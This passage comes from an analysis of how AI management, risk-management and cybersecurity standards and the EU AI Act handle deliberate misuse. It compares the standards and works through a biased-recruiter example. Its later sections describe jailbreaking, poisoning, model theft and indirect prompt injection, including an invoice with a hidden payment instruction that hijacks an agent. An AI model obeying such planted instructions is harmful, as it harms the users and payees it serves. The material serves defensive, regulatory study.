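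However, the statement applies only to controls, so a company cannot use it to drop clause 6.1.4. Under a note to the definition, the statement must also reflect every risk the company has identified and the measures against it, so an auditor can see what the company did about any form of misuse it has written down.

### Two providers, one certificate

Suppose two companies run similar chat assistants and apply for certification. The left column below lists evidence the standard requires. The entries for the two companies are invented.

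| What the auditor asks for | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | One line on misuse: "Users may commit fraud or other crimes, causing losses to third parties" | Forty pages on kinds of misuse, likely victims and test results |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Low likelihood, medium severity, within the company's limits | Separate ratings for fraud, harassment, hacking and weapons, with reasons |
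| Treatment plan and approval of the remaining risk (6.1.3) | Terms of use forbid crime; a manager has signed | Refusal training, account checks and monitoring; a manager has signed |
| Evidence of competence (7.2) | Course certificates for a compliance officer | Records of experienced fraud investigators and security testers |
| Monitoring and correction (9.1 and 10.2) | Yearly review, no incidents on file | Monthly review, nine incidents, each with a correction |

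Both providers have a document for every row. An auditor might well question Provider A, since a risk assessment must produce "valid" results and an impact assessment must consider the technical and societal context. But the standard does not define how much analysis is enough, so the outcome depends on the auditor. ISO/IEC 23894, which an auditor might consult for guidance, has no entry for a malicious user either.

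Provider B may even have the harder audit, because Provider A has promised very little and auditors check a company against its own rules as well as the standard. A company that promises a monthly review can fail by missing a month.

### What auditors can test beyond paperwork

A defender of certification would object that auditors do more than check paperwork. The standard requires staff to be competent, so an auditor can ask why a chatbot team has no one who knows about fraud. Clause 8.3 requires a company to verify that its treatments work and to revise them if they do not. If newspapers report that criminals are using Provider A's assistant, the auditor can ask whether the terms of use are working. Certification also involves repeat audits, and clause 10.1 requires continual improvement.

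Managers are also accountable under the standard. Top management must ensure that the AI management system achieves its intended results and must review it at planned intervals, and designated managers must approve the remaining risks. An executive who has signed such an approval cannot easily claim later to have been unaware of the risk of misuse.

These strengths probably make a certified company more attentive, but they depend on the company noticing the problem. Under clause 9.1, the company determines what to monitor, and a provider that does not look for fraud will find few incidents to correct. The standard also does not settle whether a crime committed with the assistant is a nonconformity. The company may have followed every step of its plan, but an auditor could argue that the standard defines "requirement" broadly enough to include expectations that are "generally implied", and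 that people expect a chatbot not to help fraudsters.

Microsoft's experience supports both sides. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, an auditor recertified Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Since its first certification in March 2025, Microsoft had added a structured method for identifying harms before release and closer senior review of higher-impact systems, the kind of improvement defenders would expect. But Microsoft was first certified without the structured method, so a customer cannot tell from the certificate alone how thoroughly a company looks for harm.

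### Which AI companies hold the certificate

Several leading AI companies announce their certification on their own websites. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes itself as the first major cloud provider to announce certification. Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance announced Google's certificate on 18 December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page gives its current scope. Anthropic (2025), Microsoft (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*), OpenAI (*Security & privacy*) and IBM also announce theirs.

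| Company | Date | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | Announced 13 January 2025 | Its AI management system |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
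| OpenAI | Not stated | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and provider |
| IBM | Not stated | Granite, its family of open models |

The French developer Mistral names other security and privacy certifications in Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?*, but not this one.

None of these scopes mentions misuse, but they differ in ways relevant to it. Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and refers users of its consumer products to a separate page, whereas OpenAI's scope explicitly includes consumer products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which audits cover which products, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

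A product can also keep its certificate after the model inside it changes. Microsoft 365 Copilot now runs on GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude as an option. Help Net Security reports that outside model suppliers go through security and privacy reviews first, but does not mention a review of how easily people could misuse their models.

The companies describe the certificate in fairly broad terms. Anthropic calls it independent validation of a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It presents its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangerous capabilities, as separate work that the certification builds on. Google Cloud is more precise, acknowledging that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

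### Why the Commission asked for a different standard

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's. The Commission therefore requested EN 18286, which focuses on complying with the Act.

The Commission does not spell out the mismatch, but parts of it are clear. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own AI objectives, chooses its definition of risk and decides which products to include. The Act fixes these matters for high-risk systems. It defines risk as harm, and a provider cannot choose to leave out a high-risk product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act, although much of the paperwork may be useful for both. The Commission's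 stated reason is this mismatch with the Act, and it does not mention the standard's thin treatment of malicious users.

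## What does the European draft on AI risk management say about deliberate misuse?

prEN 18228, the European draft on AI risk management, covers at least some deliberate misuse. JTC 21 took over the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and added a note, absent from the Act, that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". A provider that follows the draft therefore cannot ignore a form of misuse merely because the user means to do it. The provider can still leave out behaviour that it could not reasonably have foreseen, and the public text does not show where that limit lies for rare or highly skilled crimes.

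The free preview of the May 2026 draft leaves out the text of Clause 6.2.2, on misuse, and Annex A, which gives examples of hazards. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), opened the whole draft for comment but shows the text only to registered users. The public evidence on the later clauses consists of their headings, their page numbers and *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (VDE, 2026), an article by a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject.

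### What Article 9 requires

The draft has to turn Article 9 of the AI Act into working steps. Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, has four steps:

- **9(2)(a):** identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system for its intended purpose.
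- **9(2)(b):** estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under the intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- **9(2)(c):** evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after release.
- **9(2)(d):** adopt measures "designed to address the risks identified pursuant to point (a)".

Misuse appears only in Article 9(2)(b). Read literally, the paragraph would require a provider to rate the risks of misuse without first looking for them, and would not require it to do anything about them afterwards. Legislators can hardly have meant this, since nobody can rate a risk without identifying it. Article 9(5) is also evidence against the literal reading, because it requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include those in (b), and to bring the overall residual risk to an acceptable level.

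The European Commission's *Recital 65* supports the wider reading, since it expects the provider to identify risks and implement measures in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties of its own. JTC 21 seems to have followed the wider reading too, because it placed misuse under the heading "Risk identification".

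Article 9(3) sets a firmer limit by restricting the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If an employer buys software to rank job applicants and then rejects every woman on the list, the software company can do very little about that through design, so it could argue that the risk falls outside Article 9. If the employer instead uses the software's own settings to push women down the list, that argument fails because the company can change the settings. It is less clear where measures such as refusing to sell to a suspicious customer belong, since they are neither design nor technical information.

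According to the European Commission, Recital 65 also says that dealing with foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training for the high-risk AI system". This most likely refers to training the AI, although the Act also uses "training" for teaching people. If it means training the AI, a provider does not have to train its model to refuse harmful requests, which is one of the usual defences against misuse, but the recital encourages such training where necessary and appropriate. The provider would still have to reduce the risk in some other way if it was too high.

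The testing rules also focus mainly on the system's intended purpose. Tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose, and the provider must choose metrics and thresholds suited to it in advance. Article 9 does not explicitly require anyone to test the system as a malicious user would.

### Why Europe wrote its own text

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explained that the existing international standards are inadequate because they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also cannot give a presumption of conformity, because they contain only guidance.

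The JRC recommended existing product-safety standards as a reference. It wanted requirements that give strong assurance, with documented evidence, that the provider has identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks. The standard had to be clear about processes, results and the criteria for testing remedies, but it did not have to prescribe a remedy for every AI system. The brief's entry on risk management does not mention misuse, so the committee's note on intentional misuse goes beyond what the JRC stated.

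JTC 21 followed this advice. It based the draft on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management" and excluded risks to organisations from the scope. ISO 31000 now appears only in a one-page informative annex.

Product-safety methods deal with injuries, but the Act also protects rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. The committee therefore had no earlier standard to consult on how to weigh, for example, a physical injury against an invasion of privacy.

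The scope also seems to have narrowed late in the drafting. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a draft that covered potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", and reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope of the May draft mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can still count harm to society, such as a flood of fake news before an election, but it has to link that harm to an effect on somebody's health or rights.

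### Who and what the definitions cover

The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". JTC 21 added a note on intention and another explaining that this behaviour "includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users".

The draft defines a user broadly, as a "person who interacts with the AI system when deployed", so a user needs neither permission nor a contract. A thief who logs in with a stolen password is therefore a user, although the thief would not be an "intended user" in the international draft on impact assessment. The note is less certain because the public definitions do not explain the word "relevant", and a provider might argue that criminals are not relevant users of its product. A weakness of this argument is that the note only gives an example of what human behaviour includes, while the definition itself covers human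 behaviour in general.

Two notes to the definition of a hazard say that cyber threats can be hazards, and that cyber threats and vulnerabilities can cause hazards. The committee therefore had hostile people in mind when it wrote the definitions, at least those who attack the system. The notes would cover a break-in that exposes thousands of CVs. They apply less clearly to misuse of a working system, because someone who types a harmful request has not necessarily broken into anything. The definition of a cyber threat is in the paid part of the draft, and the details of such attacks fall under the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282.

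The draft defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. According to the notes in iTeh Standards' preview, interference can be economic or psychological, and it counts even if the victims lose nothing or never notice it, as with covert surveillance. This matters for intentional misuse because people who mean to do harm often hide it. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can lead to harm to health or interference with rights. A pensioner's loss of her savings to fraud could probably count as harm, since EU law protects property as a fundamental right.

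The draft defines "affected" people as those harmed when a system is used for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excludes victims of unforeseeable misuse. Consultation under the draft includes engaging with affected people or with proxies, such as charities that represent them. A provider that treats too few kinds of misuse as foreseeable may therefore never talk to the people who could have corrected that judgment.

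### Where the word "intentional" comes from

The draft cites the AI Act for its definition of misuse and states that JTC 21 added the two notes, but gives no source for the notes. They probably come from the field of medical-device safety. In May 2024, ETUC reported that the working group expected to use material from ISO's risk-management standards for medical devices. The main one, ISO 14971, contains the note on intentional misuse word for word.

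| Text | Behaviour that counts | Whose behaviour | Mention of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), on safety in standards generally | "Readily predictable" | All types of users, such as elderly people, children and people with disabilities | None |
| ISO 14971 (2019), on medical devices | "Readily predictable" | All types of users, such as lay and professional users | Intentional or unintentional |
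| AI Act, Article 3(13) | "Reasonably foreseeable" | Not specified; interaction with other systems also counts | None |
| prEN 18228 (2026) | "Reasonably foreseeable" | All types of relevant users; interaction with other systems also counts | Intentional or unintentional |

The draft follows the same sequence as ISO 14971. It starts with intended use and misuse, then covers the characteristics of the product, hazards, risk estimation, evaluation, control, overall residual risk, a review and the collection of information after release. Its source lines cite Guide 51 for the terms hazard, harm and risk, and ISO 14971 for the risk management file, which is the set of records a provider keeps.

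This history suggests that misuse is "intentional" if someone knowingly departs from the instructions, even if they mean no harm. A nurse who silences an alarm to get through a busy shift misuses the device on purpose, but she doesn't want to hurt the patient. Most intentional misuse in hospitals is probably of this kind, often with good motives. The note's wording covers both people like her and people who want to cause injury, but nothing in its history shows that JTC 21 was thinking mainly of the second group.

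Device standards have a separate term for extreme cases, "abnormal use". IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, defines it as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling through the user interface. Its examples include sabotage and reckless use. Even a malicious act is therefore not abnormal use if the manufacturer could still reasonably prevent it by redesigning the interface.

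Article 9(3) of the AI Act applies a similar idea to AI by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. The public definitions in prEN 18228 do not include "abnormal use". This is probably an advantage, because providers cannot dismiss a crime simply by classifying it as abnormal use and have to explain why they could not have foreseen or reduced the risk.

### A recruitment tool in the hands of a biased manager

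Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Managers type what they are looking for into a box. One department head does not want to hire women who might take parental leave. He can't write that down, so he asks for "unbroken full-time employment" and "no career changes since 2018", and reruns the ranking until the women in their thirties have dropped off the first page. He does this without hacking the software, and the rejected applicants never find out.

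The company's risk analysis begins with the intended purpose (6.2.1), which the company largely defines in its own documents. Here it might write "ranking applicants by their suitability for a job, in line with equality law", which puts the department head's conduct outside the intended purpose. A vaguer description could exclude less. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), draft Commission guidelines would treat feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose when a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A company that sells an all-purpose assistant and knows that employers rank applicants with it may therefore be unable to dismiss the ranking as misuse.

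Next, clause 6.2.2 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The company should have little trouble foreseeing that some managers will try to use its tool to discriminate, because discrimination in hiring is common and well documented. Under the note on intention, the company can't excuse itself by saying that the manager did it deliberately.

The company then considers which characteristics of its system matter for risk (6.2.3). Here these are the free-text box, the unlimited reruns and the fact that nobody else sees what the manager typed. Under 6.2.4, it identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. The hazard might be a criterion that stands in for sex, and the scenario might be a manager searching for one by trial and error. The hazardous situation arises when real applicants are in the pool, and the harm is interference with their right not to be discriminated against. Annex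 A gives five pages of examples that might help with this step, though its heading does not show whether any involve bad intentions.

Risk estimation (6.3) is harder. The company might assume that 1 in 100 of its 2,000 customers has such a manager, and that each of these managers wrongly pushes down 50 applicants a year. That gives 2,000 × 0.01 × 50 = 1,000 victims a year. (All these figures are invented.) The result depends heavily on the 1 in 100, which the company may have to guess. The estimated likelihood also depends on whether the company considers a single customer, where misuse is unlikely, or all 2,000, where at least one case is almost certain. An opponent who changes tactics in response to safeguards would make the estimate harder still.

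Severity causes a different problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) illustrates how product-safety assessors rate harm with three levels:

| Level | Harm to health or safety |
|---|---|
| Significant | Serious injury, permanent impairment or death |
| Moderate | Minor injury or impairment that needs medical treatment |
| Negligible | No injury, or temporary discomfort |

This scale is meant for injuries, not discrimination. A company that applied it unchanged to discrimination would wrongly rate losing a job because of one's sex as negligible. Annex C of the draft has a section on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, presumably to prevent this mistake.

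The company sets those criteria itself (4.4). The draft requires them to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and defines acceptable risk by reference to society's current values. A strict company might refuse to allow any hiring criterion that works as a substitute for sex. Another might accept the risk as long as fewer than 1 per cent of customers abuse the tool. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, so the 1 per cent threshold would be difficult to defend, but the scope clause does not rule it out. The clause on criteria runs to about four pages and could contain stricter conditions.

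Clause 8 covers testing. An ordinary test for bias feeds the tool many applications with neutral criteria and compares the results for men and women. The tool could pass easily and still help the department head discriminate, because the bias comes from what he types. To find the problem, testers have to use the tool as he would. The draft defines "performance" as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so the company can't learn anything about this kind of misuse from high performance.

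Clause 9 sets out a hierarchy of controls. VDE describes its order as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. It adds that Article 9 of the Act contains no such ranking. This is a little too strong, since Article 9(5) reserves mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate by design, but the draft does make the order clearer. For the recruitment tool, it could work like this:

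- **Design:** replace the free-text box with a fixed list of job-related criteria.
- **Protection:** warn when a criterion lowers the rank of one sex much more than the other, record every rerun, and require a second person to approve unusual changes.
- **Information:** explain in the instructions that employers must not use the tool to discriminate.

The hierarchy is useful against intentional misuse because it puts the weakest measure, information for users, last. The department head already knows that discrimination is illegal, so another warning will not stop him, and he may even learn from it which criteria to try. Information can help an honest employer catch him, but it does nothing if the employer shares his aims. VDE gives users a role in maintaining controls and monitoring, which also assumes that they want the controls to work.

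After applying its controls, the company evaluates each residual risk and then the overall residual risk. If the overall risk is not acceptable, the company is not allowed to sell the system. After release, it collects and reviews information and decides whether to act (Clause 12). Logs would be particularly valuable, since several slightly different searches followed by a shortlist of men is suspicious. prEN 18229-1, the only document that the draft makes binding by reference, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. But the logs may be stored on the employer's computers, and an employer who condones the discrimination has no reason to send them to the company.

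According to ETUC, the companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers only bias that neither the provider nor the deployer intends. It therefore does not apply if the employer as a whole wants to discriminate. If the department head discriminates in breach of company policy, the employer does not intend the bias, but the draft deals with bias from data and algorithms, and the criteria he types are neither. In both cases, prEN 18228, the risk-management draft, is the main standard that would make the provider consider him.

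The process handles this example fairly well because the behaviour is common, people can describe it in advance, and the provider can address it in the software. Following the process diligently would give the provider a better product. A careless provider could still write a short entry and set lenient criteria, but would find it harder to justify leaving out the department head than under ISO/IEC 23894.

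### How far "reasonably foreseeable" reaches

The department head is an easy case. Rare, skilled or criminal users are harder, and the text supports two readings.

On the narrow reading, the provider considers what ordinary users can be expected to do wrong, including some things they do on purpose. Recital 65 describes foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour", given a particular system's characteristics and use. This older phrase from product safety fits determined criminals poorly, because they try to be unpredictable. The word "reasonably" must also exclude something, or providers would have to list every crime anyone could imagine, and the important entries would be hard to find among the absurd ones.

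The broad reading includes anyone whose conduct a competent provider could anticipate, however bad the motive. aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to the Act, reads Article 9 as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor". The journal article *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which analyses the Act as first proposed, also recognises malicious use as a category of AI risk alongside accidents. The wording of Article 3(13) supports the broad reading, because legislators put "reasonably foreseeable" in the binding definition and "readily predictable" only in the recital. Behaviour can be foreseeable without being common, as with arson, which is rare but which cinema owners still plan for.

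The broad reading fits the definition better, because the definition does not exclude criminals. The draft's notes on intention, users and cyber threats also support this reading. But JTC 21's notes cannot change the Act, so a court or supervisory authority could still choose the narrow reading.

Much also depends on how precisely the provider has to foresee misuse. A provider can't predict the exact wording a user will use to get round a safeguard, but it can easily predict that someone will try. It can foresee much more if it describes misuse by its aim ("a user seeks help with a serious crime") than if it lists only known methods. Such a list will miss new methods, and the provider could then truthfully say it did not foresee them. The public definitions don't settle which approach the provider has to take, and this would be the most useful point for Clause 6.2.2 to clarify.

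The context of the product matters too. Most high-risk systems have a narrow job, and it would be silly to ask how a simple CV-sorting program could help someone build a weapon. But suppose the recruitment company adds a chat window for applicants that runs on a general-purpose model. An applicant might ignore the job advert and ask it about dangerous chemicals. The JRC expects the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such models, so the company cannot treat the model as somebody else's product and stop there. On the narrow reading, the request has nothing to do with recruitment and is not readily predictable. On the broad reading, people are well known to put off-topic questions to company chatbots, and the company could restrict the topics, which brings the risk within Article 9(3) as well. (Whether the model's own developer could rely on the draft is a separate legal question.)

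Even under the broad reading, a provider may not have to do much. Once it has listed misuse by a skilled criminal, it still estimates the probability and decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable. It also takes account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice and which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. For a new and rare danger, there may be no accepted practice yet. Article 9(2)(c) helps somewhat, because it requires the provider to analyse a form of misuse that nobody foresaw once it appears in the monitoring data. This works if the misuse does limited damage the first time, but it could be too late if the misuse involves a weapon.

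### When the draft could become a standard

CEN sent the draft to its members for enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue. The Swedish standards body, SIS (2026), accepted comments until 1 July, Finland's SFS until 9 July and Germany's DIN until 11 November. The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public, and the catalogue still lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

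According to ETUC, the exceptional measures of October 2025 allow CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote. This could speed up publication, but national members would lose a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry, including any changes to the clause on misuse.

The draft could still become a standard after a negative result. The quality management standard, EN 18286, failed to win enough support in the enquiry that closed in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The committee revised it, and it was published in July and appeared in the Official Journal in October.

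If prEN 18228 appears on time and the Commission again takes about three months, then by the summer of 2027 providers could have a presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers. The first high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, a date that Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, also gives for the reporting of serious incidents. That would give providers about five months to put the final text into practice. If the standard is late, Article 9 will still apply on that date, and providers would have to work out for themselves how much deliberate misuse they should foresee.

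## Do the cybersecurity standards cover people who use AI to cause harm?

The cybersecurity standards only partly cover people who use AI to cause harm. They deal with people who attack AI systems, some of whom go on to harm others. But someone who asks a working chatbot for a scam letter and gets one has not attacked the system, and none of the standards clearly covers that case.

Security standards discuss hostile people more than other standards do, so they are the natural place to look for the malicious user missing from ISO/IEC 23894. The relevant article of the AI Act and one European security standard are free to read. Only the headings of Clauses 5 to 12 of prEN 18282 are public. For ISO/IEC 27090, the evidence is the official scope statement and an outside commentary.

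### The attacks named in Article 15(5)

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under its fifth paragraph, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Providers must deal with five problems where appropriate. For the recruitment tool in the previous section, they might look like this:

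- **Data poisoning:** someone slips false records of successful hires into the data from which the tool learns.
- **Model poisoning:** the company builds on a ready-made model that a stranger has altered to favour any CV with a certain phrase.
- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion:** an applicant words a CV so that the tool misreads it.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** a rival sends in thousands of test CVs to work out what the tool learned about past applicants.
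- **Model flaws:** the Act doesn't explain this term.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning either. They suggest reading it as flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. The Act doesn't define "vulnerability", so they borrow a definition from the main US catalogue of software weaknesses, which is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker learns secrets, corrupts information or stops the system from working.

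In each of these attacks, the tool fails at its job or leaks data. The department head who used it to screen out women caused neither, and he was authorised to use it. Recital 76, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, fits him slightly better because it refers to "malicious" third parties rather than unauthorised ones. But it applies only if they exploit the system's vulnerabilities, and a recital cannot widen the article.

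Article 15(5) also mentions only technical solutions, whereas the paragraph on accidental faults requires organisational measures too. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must still take organisational measures for security. Some of the most useful precautions against misuse, such as checking who opens an account, are organisational.

### What prEN 18282 asks of a provider

JTC 21 wrote prEN 18282 to turn Article 15(5) into working requirements. It applies to high-risk systems, although providers of other systems can use it. It does not cover ordinary computer security, which is left to other standards. The draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026) accepted comments until 15 July.

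According to the table of contents on iTeh Standards, the provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets (Clause 6), then identifies vulnerabilities (7) and threats (8), and determines which risks are relevant (9). It then selects measures (10), tests them (11) and documents the results (12). Clause 10 has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the attacks listed in the Act. Clause 11 includes red-teaming and a heading on how much testers should assume an attacker knows.

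The cybersecurity standard's treatment of threats is much closer to how an adversary works than anything in ISO/IEC 23894, which has no separate step for them. Clause 8 of the cybersecurity standard covers threats in about two pages, with headings for the identification process, the scope of AI-specific threats, and the links to vulnerabilities and measures. However, the provider starts by listing the system's assets and then asks who might attack them. That list is unlikely to include things that someone could use the system to harm, such as a pensioner's savings.

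The definitions are in alphabetical order and the public sample ends at "operational vulnerability", so any definitions of "threat" and "vulnerability" come later, in the paid part. The terms before that point suggest what they cover:

| Term in prEN 18282 | Meaning, in short |
|---|---|
| Operational vulnerability | A weakness in a system's environment, configuration or use that someone can exploit to compromise its cybersecurity |
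| Cybersecurity incident | An event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets |
| Cybersecurity risk | Potential loss or disruption from an incident to the system; a note refers to harm "to an organization" |

Using a chatbot to write a convincing scam letter does not cause an incident in this sense, because the chatbot has disclosed no confidential information, its data are intact and it is still running.

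The draft does cover harm to people outside the organisation if it results from an attack on the system. It repeats the AI Act's definition of risk, which is about harm, and its introduction lists harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as a possible result of attacks. If a rival poisons the recruitment tool and it starts rejecting qualified applicants, the assessment should include the harm to those applicants.

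prEN 18282 does not set up its own risk-management system. Its findings "can be considered" in the provider's overall process, and Clause 9.3 links the acceptance of security risks to the measures that control the system's other risks. prEN 18228 has a matching link, since its notes treat cyber threats as possible hazards. But the security team can only pass on the risks it looked for. If it looked only for attacks, the risk team will have to think of the fraudster on its own. The introduction to prEN 18282 mentions "foreseeable misuse", but only as a factor in deciding how well the system should resist unauthorised third parties.

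### ISO/IEC 27090 and the ETSI standard

ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, describes the consequences of security threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate those threats (ISO/IEC, 2026). It comes from SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, rather than SC 42. JTC 21 adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of this standard.

*ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard by the specialist website ISO27001security, describes it as dealing with attacks that concern an AI system's owner, not with hackers and spammers who misuse AI against others. According to the commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. They include poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a system instructions that its operator doesn't want it to follow.

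In December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), Europe's third official standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that the analysis cover attacks such as data poisoning. Provision 5.1.4-5 comes closest to addressing misuse. It recommends telling users which uses are prohibited, but such warnings do little to prevent deliberate misuse.

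ETSI also recommends helping "affected entities", who may never have used the system, but only during and after a cybersecurity incident. A pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter would probably not qualify, because no such incident has taken place.

These texts do mention malicious use. The contents list of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) has one clause on types of attack and a separate one, less than a page long, on "Misuse of AI". *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, also distinguishes the security of AI from its malicious use, and covers only the former. Security experts can reasonably limit their task in this way, but this leaves malicious use to the risk-management standards, which contain little about it.

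### Cases that involve both an attack and misuse

A security standard applies when the person has broken into, tricked or stolen something. Some people do this in order to hurt somebody else. The table compares three such cases with an ordinary harmful request. The third column follows from the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk.

| Case | Closest term in prEN 18282 | Who counts as the victim | Who else may suffer |
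|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets round a chatbot's refusals | Direct prompt injection | The provider | Whoever the answer helps to harm |
| A thief copies a model | Model theft | The model's owner | Anyone the thief then uses it against |
| A stranger hijacks an AI agent | Indirect prompt injection | The organisation that runs the agent | The agent's user and the people it contacts |
| A customer asks for harmful help and gets it | None that clearly fits | Nobody | The person harmed |

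Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaking, the practice of getting round an AI system's refusals, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. Jailbreaking fits well with the draft's definition of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a system "crafted input" to make it behave contrary to its intended use. The draft's page or so on threats to generative models may include measures against jailbreaking. However, a public chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 15(5) would not apply to it.

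The cybersecurity standards also leave a gap when a provider hasn't trained its model to refuse fraud. A user who tricks a model into writing a fraudulent letter it was trained to refuse has attacked the model. But if the model has no such training, the user can simply ask for the letter, and there may be no attack to record, even though the letter and the victim are the same.

A strict auditor could try to close this gap with two definitions in the draft. The notes on "model flaw" include "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", so a missing refusal could be a flaw. An "attack" includes an attempt to "make unauthorized use of an asset", which could cover fraud by a customer who is allowed to use the chatbot, if the provider's terms prohibit using it for fraud. These readings depend on how the provider has written its terms and described the intended behaviour. Even under these readings,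 the fraud would not be a cybersecurity incident unless it compromised the system or its assets.

**Model theft** is the case the security standards cover best. prEN 18282 classes it as a confidentiality attack and gives it its own measures and tests. ISO/IEC 27090 also covers it. ETSI requires "proportionate" protection for model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) where they could be confidential. It also requires developers who give outsiders access through a programming interface to guard against attacks through it, for example by limiting how fast outsiders can send requests.

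It is less clear what the protection should be proportionate to. ISO27001security describes the loss as one of valuable intellectual property. An owner who thinks only in those terms might protect a dangerous model lightly because it has little commercial value. A thief could then remove its refusals and run it where the provider can't see the logs. If the developer publishes the weights, there is nothing left to steal, but a malicious user can do the same things with them. (The Act has separate security duties for the most capable general-purpose models.)

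An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as reading invoices and paying them. A stranger could hijack the agent by sending an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from a document, not from the user. ETSI's standard helps by requiring developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers cannot pay the stranger.

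Security methods work well in this case because the attacker is an outsider and the victims include the people the system is meant to serve. They help much less if the user is the criminal and tells the agent to send false invoices to ten thousand small businesses, because the agent is then obeying its authorised user and needs only permission to send email.

### Do security methods already solve the problem?

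A security expert might object that this distinction relies too much on definitions. Security specialists have studied hostile people for decades, and Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so software security measures can apply to it, with some limitations. The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to include protecting "other persons affected by cyberthreats". Nolte and colleagues think this wider definition may also apply to the AI Act, because the AI Act accepts certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act.

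Threat modelling, red-teaming, limits on the number of requests, and the user activity logs that ETSI requires all help against misuse. But a provider that used only these standards would still lack two things.

A security team would have no reason to give full weight to victims outside the system. The Cybersecurity Act protects other people from cyber threats, but Article 15(5) of the AI Act is limited to attacks that exploit a system's vulnerabilities. ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A team that counts only its company's losses could therefore reach the same conclusion as the chat company in the earlier example, which had little financial reason to protect pensioners from fraud.

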